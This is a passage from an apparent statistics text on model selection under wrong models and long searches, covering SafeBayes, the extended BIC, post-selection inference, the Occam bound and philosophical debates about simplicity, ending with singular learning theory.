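1. **Define the new cases and the loss.** Decide whether the model will predict new pupils at the same schools, pupils at new schools or next year's results, and which mistakes matter most. Every later split should imitate that use.
2. **Set aside a final test set if the data allow it.** Choose its size from the precision the user needs. If the remaining data would be too few to fit the models well, plan nested cross-validation instead.
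3. **Choose a model from the rest.** For a few models with standard likelihoods, use AICc for prediction or BIC for finding a small true model. In other cases, use repeated five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation, with all data preparation inside the folds. Bayesian analysts can use Pareto-smoothed leave-one-out and refit where k̂ is too high.
4. **Compare AIC with leave-one-out for the leading models.** The leave-one-out loss should exceed the training loss by roughly one nat per parameter. A much larger gap suggests influential observations, too many parameters for the sample or a wrong model.
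5. **Treat near-ties as ties.** If the difference between two models is small compared with its standard error, choose the one that is cheaper to use or easier to explain, or average their predictions.
6. **Score the chosen model once on the final set.** Report that score with its standard error, and then refit the model on all the data if it is going into use. An analyst who changes the model because of this score needs new data to measure the error of the revised version.

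## Wrong models and long searches

An analyst can calculate AIC, BIC or a code length correctly and still choose a poor model, often because every candidate is wrong or because there were so many candidates that one was bound to fit well by chance.

### The no-hypercompression inequality

When one of the candidates is true, MDL and Bayesian selection are protected by the limit on lucky savings: a code fixed in advance beats the true distribution by K bits or more with a probability of at most 2⁻ᴷ. This limit is called the no-hypercompression inequality. To see where it comes from, let p be the true distribution and q the distribution that corresponds to the code. Over data sets drawn from p, the ratio q(x)/p(x) has an average of

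Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) ≤ 1

If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, the probability that it reaches 2ᴷ, which corresponds to a saving of K bits, is at most 2⁻ᴷ. According to Grünwald and Roos, all the proofs that MDL finds the true distribution rely on this inequality.

If no candidate is true, the most an analyst can hope for is the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, p̃. The data still come from the true distribution p, so the average ratio is now

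Σ p(x) × q(x)/p̃(x)

Here p and p̃ do not cancel, and the sum can be far above 1. Other distributions may then beat the best candidate by many bits.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example with two candidate models, a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads and a coin with a 0.8 chance. If the real coin is fair, the candidates are equally wrong. But each head moves the comparison 2 bits towards the 0.8 coin and each tail moves it 2 bits back, so 60 heads in 100 tosses put the 0.8 coin 40 bits ahead. An analyst who started with equal odds would then favour it by about a trillion to one. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, one candidate beats the other by at least 12 bits 62% of the time. If one of the candidates were true, the inequality would limit the chance of the other beating it by that much to 1 in 4,096.

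A mixture of the two candidates can also predict better than either one. A forecaster who always gives each candidate half the weight predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is the coin's true probability, and loses 1 bit per toss. Either candidate alone loses 1.32 bits per toss on average. Over 100 tosses the mixture is about 32 bits better than either candidate, even though both describe the coin poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for a mixture that predicts much better than the best single distribution in the model.

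### A regression that goes wrong

Their main experiment shows the same effect in ordinary linear regression. To generate each observation, they tossed a fair coin:

- On tails, they drew 50 predictors independently from a standard normal distribution. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus normal noise with a variance of 1/20.
- On heads, they set all the predictors and the outcome to exactly zero.

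The candidates were regressions on the first p predictors, for every p from 0 to 50, with standard priors. Their only false assumption was that the noise had the same variance everywhere. The regression with p = 4 contained the true regression function, predicted best in squared error and was closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The points at zero lay exactly on the true function, so they looked harmless.

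Bayesian model averaging performed excellently without those easy points, but with them it gave most of its weight to models with far too many predictors. Over the first 100 observations, its squared error averaged about three times that of the best model, and it also underestimated its own error. It eventually recovered, but needed more data to do so with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. This suggests that with infinitely many candidates it might never recover. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that this can happen in a more artificial classification problem.

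Grünwald and van Ommen also tried other selection methods on the same data, using the small-sample version of AIC:

| Method | Below about 150 observations | With more data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | Error rises at first; orders far too high | Recovers slowly |
| AICc and generalised cross-validation | Similar to Bayes | Recover less well than Bayes |
| Leave-one-out | Error rises at first | Still often selects too many predictors |
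| BIC and ten-fold cross-validation | Error rises at first | Find order 4, with lower error than leave-one-out |
| SafeBayes (described below) | Error falls from the start; finds order 4 quickly | Stays accurate |

Cross-validation was therefore not a reliable defence in small samples. BIC did poorly at first but eventually settled on the right order, which the Bayesian calculation it approximates did not.

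The easy points cause the trouble because they favor models that underestimate the noise. A large regression can do so by following the noisy points closely. At an easy point every predictor is zero, so errors in the coefficients have no effect and the regression's narrow prediction is correct. Cutting the predicted variance to a quarter saves 1 bit at each such point. At the noisy points, uncertainty about dozens of coefficients widens the averaged prediction. The average is therefore narrow where there is no noise and wide where there is some, which no single candidate with constant variance can match. The losses at the noisy points are smaller than the savings at the easy points, even though the fitted function is wrong almost everywhere except at the easy points.

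In one run, the Bayesian average was more than 30 nats (43 bits) ahead of the best single regression after about 90 observations. If the model and prior had been right, the probability of this would have been less than 1 in ten trillion. The large models gave better log loss when averaged, which is enough for an analyst who wants only that, but not for one who wants the regression function or a low squared error. MDL has the same problem, because normalised maximum likelihood gives almost the same code lengths as the Bayesian average.

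The effect was much smaller when only a quarter of the points were easy, and when the easy points had a little noise. When the true coefficients were ten times larger, Bayes found the right order shortly after 50 observations. A widely recommended prior prevented the problem when half of the points were easy, but when three quarters were easy, the errors were 20 times larger than in the main experiment.

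Grünwald and van Ommen concede that an analyst would probably notice easy points this obvious, and that nobody knew how often less obvious versions occur in practice. Grünwald and Roos report that Rianne de Heide later found the problem in some real data sets.

### SafeBayes and its price

The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior:

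posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

The power η is called the learning rate. With η = 0.4, 100 tosses count as 40, and the 0.8 coin's lead over the 0.2 coin falls from 40 bits to 16. The prior keeps more influence, so a large model needs stronger evidence.

Choosing η by the usual Bayesian score does not work. That score is the log loss of the averaged prediction, which hypercompression makes misleadingly low, and it tends to favour values near 1. SafeBayes uses a different score:

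1. The analyst picks a range of values for η. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each value, the algorithm goes through the data in order and calculates the posterior from the earlier observations.
3. It scores the next observation by the log loss of each parameter setting separately, averaged over the posterior.
4. It selects the η with the lowest total.

For the 0.2 and 0.8 coins with equal weights, the score in step 3 is 1.32 bits per toss, although their averaged prediction loses only 1 bit. The score leaves out any improvement that comes from averaging the members' predictions. In the regression experiment, SafeBayes usually chose an η of about 0.4.

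The gap between these two losses at η = 1 is also a useful warning sign of a wrong model. For the model of unknown bias with a uniform prior, it totals 3.7 bits over 100 tosses with 60 heads, and about 7 bits over 10,000. For the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, when the real coin is fair, it averages about 7 bits over 100 tosses and nearly 80 over 10,000. If either coin were the real one, the total would level off at about 1 bit. The analyst has to sum the gap over the whole series, because at any one moment the posterior may put nearly all its weight on one wrong coin, which makes the gap small.

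SafeBayes was slightly less accurate than standard Bayes in the main experiment when the model was correct. With 100 observations and 25 values of η, it requires computing 2,500 posteriors, which is easy only if the posteriors have a formula. Its choice of η also depends on the order of the data, even when that order is arbitrary. Grünwald and van Ommen write in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that SafeBayes cannot handle every kind of wrong model.

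The evidence on real data is mixed. Grünwald and van Ommen mention a 2013 test in which standard Bayes did somewhat better than a related method on most data sets. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) gives real examples in which a lower learning rate substantially improved the results. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that η makes almost no difference to predictions once the sample is large enough for the posterior to concentrate. That fits the regression experiment, where the damage occurred while the posterior was still spread over very different regressions.

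An analyst who can see what is wrong with the model should correct it first. In this experiment, that means letting the noise variance change with the predictors. SafeBayes is for cases where the model is useful but nobody knows how to improve it.

### Paying for a long search

Suppose someone tosses 1,000 fair coins 100 times each. About 57 of them will land the same way at least 60 times, and the most lopsided will typically land the same way about 67 times. If a coin with 67 heads is judged alone, a biased-coin model fitted to its tosses encodes them in 8.5 fewer bits than the fair-coin model, and AIC, BIC and MDL would all select the biased model.

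The same thing happens with predictors in a regression. In a large sample, AIC keeps a useless predictor 15.7% of the time, so out of 1,000 useless, uncorrelated predictors it would keep about 157. Those 157 would together lower the training loss by about 413 bits, and AIC would fall by 258 units even after its penalties, as if the model were much better. But as with a fair coin fitted at 0.6, the loss on new data rises by as much as the training loss falls, so the model would predict an equally large new sample about 413 bits worse than a regression with none of these predictors.

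MDL deals with this by including the choice of variables in the message. Grünwald and Roos describe a natural code for choosing k variables out of m. The sender first states k, which takes log₂(m + 1) bits because k can be anything from 0 to m. The sender then states which k variables they are, so the total is

log₂(m + 1) + log₂ C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With 1,000 variables, stating k takes 10 bits whatever its value, so this part does not affect the comparison. Naming the variables takes another 10 bits for one variable, 19 for two and 78 for ten. Naming AIC's 157 variables would take about 622 bits, more than the 413 they save, before any charge for their coefficients.

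The no-hypercompression inequality shows why 10 bits is the right penalty for one variable. A single code fixed in advance has a probability of at most 2^(−K−10) of saving K + 10 bits by luck. With 1,000 such codes, the probability that at least one does so is at most about 2⁻ᴷ, the same limit as for one code saving K bits without a search. The penalty depends on how many choices the analyst was prepared to accept, even if the computer never examined most of them.

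Jiahua Chen and Zehua Chen proposed a similar correction to BIC in 2008. Their extended BIC is

BIC + 2γ ln C(m, k)

with γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary BIC. Setting γ = 1 charges the same amount for naming the variables as the MDL code. *Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models* (2011) explains the correction as a prior that gives equal probability to each number of variables, and then to each subset of that size. Ordinary BIC treats all subsets alike. Since most subsets of 1,000 variables contain about 500, this amounts to expecting about half of the variables to matter.

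With 10,000 observations and 1,000 uncorrelated candidates, the criteria compare as follows:

| Criterion | Penalty for the first variable | Useless variables that pass, out of 1,000 | Chance of keeping a real effect of 4 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.0 | 157 | 99% |
| BIC | 9.2 | 2.4 | 83% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 0.5 | 16.1 | 0.06 | 49% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 1 | 23.0 | 0.002 | 21% |

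The last column shows the drawback of this protection. *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (2019) reports that if the number of variables grows in proportion to n^κ, the extended BIC is consistent, under some further conditions, when γ > 1 − 1/(2κ). If there are always as many variables as observations, κ = 1 and γ must exceed 0.5. If the number of variables grows more slowly than √n, ordinary BIC is enough.

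This matters most in fields such as genetics, where variables can far outnumber observations. According to *Selection Consistency of EBIC for GLIM with Non-canonical Links* (2011), AIC, BIC and cross-validation are no longer appropriate for selecting variables there. But if many coefficients are close to zero without being exactly zero, there may be no definite set of relevant variables to find, and the analyst would do better to judge the model by its predictions.

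### Tests and intervals after selection

The usual p-values and confidence intervals assume that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data. If the analyst used the same data to select the variables, the calculation doesn't account for the selection, which kept only variables with large estimates.

AIC's threshold is 1.41 standard errors, and 32% of the useless variables that pass it are significant at the 5% level, instead of 5%. A stricter criterion raises this share. With 10,000 observations, BIC's threshold is 3.03 standard errors, so every useless variable it keeps is significant, and every 95% interval for one of them excludes the true value of zero. BIC keeps far fewer useless variables, but readers cannot identify them from their p-values.

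Selection also exaggerates real effects. If a variable's true effect is one standard error, AIC keeps the variable in about 35% of samples, and the estimates in those samples average twice the true effect.

The simplest remedy is to select the variables on one half of the data and calculate the tests and intervals on the other half, which makes the standard errors about 1.4 times as large. Using a new study for the tests and intervals is better still. Ding and colleagues say that consistent selection means, in practice, that a follow-up study of similar size should confirm that the important variables are significant and should not find the others significant. An analyst who has to use all the data for both steps can allow for the search by requiring stronger evidence. With 1,000 candidates, for example, dividing the 5% level by 1,000 gives a threshold of 0.00005 for each p-value.

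### When the source of the data changes

Neither AIC nor a random held-out sample can detect a later change in the source of the data. Suppose the coin that landed heads 60 times is replaced with one whose chance of heads is 0.4. A random held-out sample of the old tosses would still give an estimated loss of about 97 bits per 100 tosses for the model fitted at 0.6. That model's expected loss on the new coin is 108.8 bits per 100 tosses, compared with 100 for a fair-coin model.

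The remedy is to collect outcomes from the new setting and keep scoring the model on them. If the old coin's true chance of heads was 0.6, the fitted coin's loss over 100 tosses would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 bits, so a total of 108.8 bits is four standard deviations above the expected loss. Before the model is used, testing it on held-out data from the most recent period, or from a whole hospital or region, gives some idea of how well it predicts after changes of that kind.

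### Checks to run

Residuals are the first thing to examine, because they can reveal a fault that all the candidates share. In the regression experiment, a plot of the residuals against the predictors would show almost no error at half of the points. For the coin, an analyst can count the runs, or unbroken stretches of heads or tails. If the chance of heads is constant, 60 heads and 40 tails form 49 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8. The earlier example of 60 heads followed by 40 tails has only two runs.

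A posterior predictive check generalizes this comparison. The analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model and checks whether some feature of the real data would be unusual among them. The fitting should not already have matched that feature. In the coin example, the number of heads would be no use, because data sets simulated from the fitted model also average about 60 heads.

Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, chose the learning rate η with a check based on the log-likelihood. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) then proved that in linear regression with normal errors of known variance, this check gives the same p-value for every η, so it cannot guide the choice of η in that setting.

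Refitting on resampled data shows how much the choice of model depends on chance. The analyst draws n observations from the data with replacement, repeats the whole selection procedure, and does this a few hundred times. For the coin with 60 heads, AIC selects the model with an unknown bias in about 70% of the resamples and BIC in about 46%, so neither choice is secure. Drawing with replacement duplicates some observations, which makes chance patterns look stronger, so on average AIC keeps a useless variable in about 32% of resamples, compared with 16% of fresh samples. Drawing random halves without replacement avoids this, although smaller samples are more likely to miss real effects. A stable choice can still be wrong, because nearly every resample of the regression data would contain easy points, which would cause the same mistake each time.

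Finally, the analyst should keep a record of every model tried, including abandoned transformations, subgroups and outlier rules. If earlier results suggested later attempts, a simple count understates the search, and only new data can show how well the chosen model predicts. Otherwise, the number of bits to add for the search is the base-2 logarithm of the count. An analyst who could combine any of 8 transformations, 4 outlier rules and 5 subgroups had 160 possible analyses. Naming one of them takes 7.3 bits, which is more than the 2.9 bits by which the fitted coin beat the fair coin.

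## Why a shorter description should predict better

An analyst who picks the best of 160 analyses needs extra bits to name it, because only a few analyses can have short names. The same counting limits how far a rule's training error can fall below its error on new data, whichever rule the analyst picks. This is the clearest argument for expecting short descriptions to predict well. It also bears on the old philosophical question of whether anything justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well.

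### Counting the short rules

Suppose a rule that answers yes or no, such as a spam filter, is tested on 20 questions whose correct answers were each decided by a fair coin toss. Any given rule has about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right. At most 1,024 rules can have codewords of 10 bits or fewer, so the probability that any of them gets all 20 right is at most about 1 in 1,000. But there can be about a billion rules with 30-bit codewords, and on average about a thousand of those would get all 20 right by luck.

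The general argument allows for rules that make some mistakes:

1. The n training cases and all future cases are independent draws from one source.
2. For a single rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its training error is more than ε below its out-of-sample error. The limit is e^(−2nε²).
3. The analyst fixes a code for the rules before seeing the data. By the Kraft inequality, the values of 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, where L is the length of a rule's codeword in bits.
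4. The analyst accepts a total risk δ of being misled and gives each rule the share 2^(−L)δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives each rule its own allowance.
5. The shares add up to at most δ, so with a probability of at least 1 − δ no rule exceeds its allowance.

The conclusion, often called the Occam bound, holds for all the rules at once:

out-of-sample error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

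The analyst may therefore search the rules in any way at all and still rely on the limit for the one chosen. With 50,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the allowances are:

| Length of the rule in bits | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.3 |
| 50,000 | 58.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 263 |

No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound is uninformative for any rule longer than about 144,000 bits, such as one of a million bits. The bound is tighter for a rule that makes no training mistakes. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version for that case: the out-of-sample error is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a 1,000-bit rule, this is 1.4%.

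The bound also suggests how to trade fit against length. A rule of 100 bits with a training error of 12% has an out-of-sample error of at most 14.7%, while for a rule of 10,000 bits with a training error of 2%, the limit is 28.3%. An analyst who wants the better guarantee would choose the short rule. The long rule may still predict better, because the bound only limits how large its error can be.

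### What the argument does not assume

None of the five steps depends on the world being simple. If no short rule predicts well, the analyst will see that the short rules have high training errors. Suppose coin tosses decide all 50,000 training answers. With a probability of at least 95%, every rule of up to 1,000 bits will then get at least 41.7% of them wrong. A rule that memorises the answers has no training error, but it will almost certainly need at least close to 50,000 bits. Its allowance is then about 59 points, which covers its real error rate of 50%.

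The argument depends on having few candidate hypotheses, not on their being simple in the ordinary sense. Short descriptions are one way to keep the number small. Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978 that he would have obtained the same results for any set of hypotheses of the same size, however complicated its members (recounted in Sterkenburg, 2023, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument*). Daniel Herrmann later described an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from a small set of deliberately complicated hypotheses and has the same kind of guarantee. Even convoluted rules can have short descriptions, since an analyst could number 1,024 of them and give each a 10-bit name.

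The first step assumes that future cases come from the same source as the training cases. To study what can happen when they don't, Yang and colleagues compared two ways for a language model to solve problems with nested parts. One model wrote all its steps in a single growing text, while the other solved each part in a separate text that showed only that part. With enough training data, both were accurate on problems like those in training. On problems whose solutions were only modestly longer, the first model failed and the second remained accurate. The single text had allowed shortcuts, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer. Such a shortcut can have a shorter description than the correct rule, so a preference for short rules may select it.

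### Choosing the code and the language

As with any code length, the code has to be fixed before seeing the data. A code invented afterwards could use a single bit to describe a rule that memorised 50,000 coin tosses. The formula would then put the rule's error at 0.6% at most, when its true error on new tosses is 50%.

Even a code fixed in advance depends on a choice of language, and a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. Grünwald describes a partial answer, the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs that print the same data differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter, a program written in one language that runs programs written in the other.

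With limited data, that constant can matter a great deal. Suppose the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte. A rule of 1,000 bits in one language could then take 11,000 in the other. With 50,000 cases, this raises the rule's allowance from 8.3 points to 27.6, but with five million cases it rises only from 0.8 points to 2.8. In small samples, the choice of language can determine which hypothesis has the shorter code. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the code lengths for the fair coin and the unknown bias differed by less than one bit, so a constant of thousands of bits could easily reverse their order.

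The theorem does not identify any one language as the natural choice either. For any rule, however strange, someone can design a general-purpose language in which 0 stands for that rule and 1 introduces an ordinary program. The bound is valid in that language too, as long as its designer had not seen the data. An analyst who can't decide between two languages can use both by adding one bit to each codeword to show which language it belongs to. With 50,000 cases and a rule of 1,000 bits, the extra bit adds less than 0.01 points to the allowance.

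A broad language therefore adds little to the allowance if it can still express the useful rules briefly. Yang and colleagues give the example of replacing an expert's list of rules with a general list a million times as long. This adds only 20 bits to the length of each rule, which would raise an allowance of 8.3 points to 8.4.

### Why no-free-lunch theorems do not contradict the bound

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved what are now called no-free-lunch theorems. In one common form, all methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible labelling of those cases. In another, every learning method fails in some situations where a different method succeeds. Pedro Domingos used these results against Occam's razor, arguing that for every domain where the simpler rule is more accurate, there is another where the more complex rule is.

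Domingos was right about that, but the Occam bound limits only the gap between training error and out-of-sample error, not the errors themselves. Suppose one analyst uses a code that favours short programs, and another uses a code that gives a one-bit name to a particular rule that takes 20,000 bits in the first code. The second analyst will need far less data to find that rule if it is the true one, but the first will do better if the truth is a short program that the second code makes long. Each analyst's bound holds in both cases. In most of the worlds that the theorems average over, the correct answers follow no pattern, so neither analyst finds a good rule with a short name, and both can see this from their high training errors.

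Sterkenburg calls guarantees of this sort model-relative. An analyst who supplies a set of rules can be confident of finding nearly the best rule in it, but no theorem can guarantee that the set contains a good one. Confidence that it does has to come from knowledge of the subject.

### Forster and Sober on Akaike's theorem

Philosophers of science usually discussed simplicity through curve fitting. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every data point, yet scientists prefer a smoother curve that misses most of them. On the traditional view, the data cannot determine the form of the curve, so scientists must choose it using prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory. Forster and Sober (1994) argued in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* that Akaike's theorem had changed this, because AIC uses the data to choose between families of curves.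 AIC's estimate includes the number of parameters, so simplicity helps to identify the curve that will predict best, even if nobody believes that the truth is simple. Norton writes in *Simplicity in Model Selection* that it was a revelation to philosophers that statisticians already had rules with simplicity built in.

Critics objected that anyone could get a better AIC by tailoring a model to the data. After seeing 60 heads in 100 tosses, an analyst could propose a model containing only a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. This model has no free parameters, so its AIC is 134.6, better than 136.6 for the model with unknown bias and 138.6 for the fair coin. Forster and Sober had raised this problem themselves. The reply is that AIC's correction is an average over data sets for a model fixed beforehand. An analyst who would have proposed 0.57 after 57 heads was really using the model with unknown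 bias, so the penalty for one parameter applies. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, gives the same answer for learning theory, where the guarantees also concern what will probably happen, as judged before anyone draws the sample.

AIC's inconsistency seems a more serious problem, since it keeps a useless parameter about 16% of the time even in very large samples. Forster replied that the chosen curve still approaches the true one, because the estimates of the useless coefficients shrink towards zero. He also doubted that the smallest true family is worth finding, because which family is smallest depends on how we describe the parameters. His reply is a good defence of AIC for someone who wants predictions, but it does not help a scientist who wants to know whether an effect exists.

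A third criticism is that the number of parameters depends on how we write the model. We could write a coin's chance of heads as a + b, which uses two parameters but describes the same coins as one parameter would. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, but with a large enough α they can separate the yes cases from the no cases in data sets of any size, if the points are suitably placed. AIC's derivation handles the coin, because the Fisher information for a and b has only one independent direction, so the right count is 1. It does not handle the sine curves, because their likelihood has too many separate peaks to be approximated by the derivation's parabola around a single best value. The parameter count is reliable only under the conditions of the derivation, so it cannot serve as a general definition of simplicity.

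### The case for minimum message length

Forster and Sober took the success of AIC, which uses no priors, as evidence against Bayesian philosophy of science. In *Bayes not Bust!*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) defended the Bayesian view, arguing that minimum message length (MML), which does use priors, is a better formal account of simplicity.

Forster and Sober also argued that Bayesians cannot explain a preference for simple families. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so the family of lines can never be more probable than the family of parabolas. Dowe and colleagues reply that MML compares messages that each state one particular curve. Stating a parabola takes more bits than stating a line, and the extra bits are worthwhile only if they shorten the rest of the message by more than their own length.

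A related objection was that no exact value of a continuous parameter has any probability of being true, so scientists should aim for predictive accuracy instead. In MML, an estimate is only as precise as the data justify. For 100 coin tosses and a uniform prior, the code that is shortest on average uses ten possible estimates. Any result from 50 to 66 heads gives the estimate 0.58, which is best read as "somewhere around 0.58". For 60 heads, naming that estimate takes 2.6 bits and encoding the tosses with it takes 97.2, a total of 99.8 bits, almost the same as the 100 bits needed if the coin is assumed to be fair. The estimate can be awkward as a forecast, because 49 heads give 0.41 and 50 give 0.58.

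Their most instructive comparison is between two models of 1,000 measurements that lie between 0 and 1. The first model spreads probability evenly over the whole range. The second leaves a gap from a to b and spreads probability evenly over the rest, so it has two parameters, a and b.

Even if there is no real gap, the widest empty stretch between neighbouring points is typically about (ln n)/n, or 0.007 for n = 1,000. Fitting a gap there makes every observed point slightly more probable and lowers the training log loss by about 1,000 × 0.007 = 7 nats. AIC's correction for two parameters is 2 nats, so AIC selects the false gap practically every time. More data make this worse, because the reduction in log loss grows with ln n. About 7 of the next 1,000 measurements will fall in the supposed gap, where the fitted model gives them a probability of zero and the log loss is infinite.

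An MML message has to include both ends of the gap. Stating each end to the best precision, about 1/n, takes about 6.9 nats. Rounding the ends adds about 2 nats, and we subtract 0.7 because the order of the two ends doesn't matter. The total is 15.1 nats, so MML accepts a gap only if it is wider than about 0.015. Points drawn from a uniform distribution leave a gap that wide in only about 1 sample in 4,000.

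The example counts against AIC less than it seems to, because AIC's derivation requires a smooth likelihood, and here the likelihood jumps whenever an end of the gap crosses a data point. Dowe and colleagues anticipate this defence and reply that AIC then gives no answer. BIC's derivation has the same requirement. BIC penalizes the two parameters by 6.9 nats and would select a false gap in about 63% of large samples. The fault therefore lies in applying a standard penalty per parameter when the data locate these two far more precisely than usual.

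Dowe and colleagues also use a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott posed in 1948. It arises if the clinic that measures 1,000 patients twice each doesn't know the variance of its measurement error, σ². Two measurements lie closer to their own average than to the patient's real mean, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is too low. As the number of patients grows, it approaches σ²/2, while MML's estimate approaches the correct value, σ². But the best variance for predicting a new measurement from a patient's average is 1.5σ², because the average also differs from the patient's real mean. Over 2,000 new measurements, predictions based on the maximum-likelihood variance lose about 1,300 bits compared with those based on 1.5σ², and predictions based on σ² lose about 140. Dowe and colleagues conclude that inferring the source of the data and predicting new data are different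 goals, and that science has both.

The simulation evidence for minimum message length (MML) is more one-sided than it should be. In one experiment by Chris Wallace, the methods chose a polynomial to approximate a trigonometric curve from 10 noisy points. The mean squared prediction error was 15.8 (median 0.80) for a variant of AIC and 0.19 (median 0.12) for MML. But the candidates included polynomials of degree 8, which have nine coefficients to estimate from the ten points. Large-sample corrections are known to fail in that situation, and Wallace did not test AICc, the version of AIC corrected for small samples. A later comparison on autoregressions did include AICc, and MML still had the lowest squared prediction error.

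### What learning theory justifies

Sterkenburg examines in two papers how much of Occam's razor can be defended against these objections. The first paper uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures the flexibility of a class of rules without counting parameters. It is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no on them. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in a triangle in every possible way, but they cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The one-parameter sine curves have an infinite VC dimension.

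Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that training error is a reliable guide for a whole class at once, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. Sterkenburg argues from this that people who want training error to be a reliable guide should choose a class with a low VC dimension, as far as their knowledge of the subject allows. That qualification is essential because the simplest class contains only one rule, which leaves nothing to learn. The argument applies only to classes, and gives no reason to think that one rule is better than another because it is simpler.

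Often nobody knows enough to choose one small class. Structural risk minimisation, another of Vapnik's methods, starts with a series of classes and selects the rule that minimises training error plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the rule's class. John Norton's view of induction suggests that this is circular, because a preference for simple classes would help only if the truth lay in one of them.

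Sterkenburg replies that the preference helps a lot if the analyst is lucky and does little harm otherwise. For example, there might be 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. The guarantee for each method limits how much worse the selected rule can be than the best one available. The penalised method has a tighter limit than minimising training error over the largest class if the best rule lies in any of the first 95 classes. Its limit is 44% smaller if the best rule lies in the 25th class, and about 2% larger if the best rule lies only in the 100th.

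That does not help an unlucky analyst whose original limit was already too loose to use. But the analyst will usually notice the problem, because the selected rule will have a high training error or come from one of the most complex classes. Either result is a reason to reconsider the candidates. This seems a sound answer to the charge of circularity, though it justifies only a way of working and does not show that simple theories are more likely to be true.

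The conclusion has other limits. The analyst chooses and orders the classes, so the theory cannot show that everyone should prefer straight lines to parabolas. Sterkenburg has no proof that every method with such guarantees must trade fit for simplicity, and he suggests that cross-validation might be an exception. He also accepts the common view among philosophers that criteria such as AIC cannot explain why astronomers preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. He defers discussion of the very large neural networks that predict well with no explicit penalty for complexity.

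## Models whose parameters cannot simply be counted

AIC, BIC and the large-sample formula for MDL all use the parameter count k to measure flexibility. This works badly for singular models, in which many parameter settings give the same distribution, and for interpolating models, which are flexible enough to fit their training data exactly. Mixtures and other hidden-variable models are singular, as are large neural networks, many of which also interpolate.

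### A mixture of two kinds of coin

Suppose a mint makes fair coins but may own a faulty machine. A fraction a of its coins come from that machine and land heads with probability 0.5 + b, where b is between −0.1 and 0.1. An analyst tosses each of n coins ten times and fits a and b.

If every coin is fair, many pairs of values are correct. Either a = 0, so no coin comes from the faulty machine and b can be anything, or b = 0, so the faulty machine also makes fair coins and a can be anything. The expected excess log loss is about 20a²b² nats per coin, which is zero along both of these lines. AIC and BIC rely on the loss being shaped like a parabola around a single lowest point, but here the lowest points form two lines. The Fisher information matrix also has no inverse there, because the loss has no curvature along the lines.

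In a regular (non-singular) model, two useless parameters lower minus twice the log-likelihood by 2 on average. In this mixture they lower it by only about 1.25 on average in large samples, so the right penalty is about 2.5 instead of AIC's 4. For other mixtures, AIC's fixed penalty can be too small in large samples. John Hartigan showed in 1985 that if the components are normal distributions with unrestricted means, the improvement from a useless component grows without limit as n grows.

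### Watanabe's replacement for k/2

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures volume instead of counting parameters. Take all the parameter settings whose expected excess loss per observation is below a small number ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this set:

volume ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the real log canonical threshold, or learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, the set is an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε in each of k directions, so λ = k/2 and m = 1. In a singular model, λ is at most k/2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes how each direction contributes to λ. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2, one in which it rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and an unused direction contributes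 nothing. A coin whose chance of heads is written as a + b therefore has λ = 1/2, as it would with one parameter.

The mint's mixture has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. When ε falls from 1/10,000 to 1/1,000,000, the share of settings that qualify falls from about 11% to 1.6%, a factor of 7. In a regular model with two parameters, it would fall by a factor of 100.

The marginal likelihood depends mainly on settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n, so the same exponent appears in its expansion, which *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states as

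−ln p(data) ≈ log loss at the true setting + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

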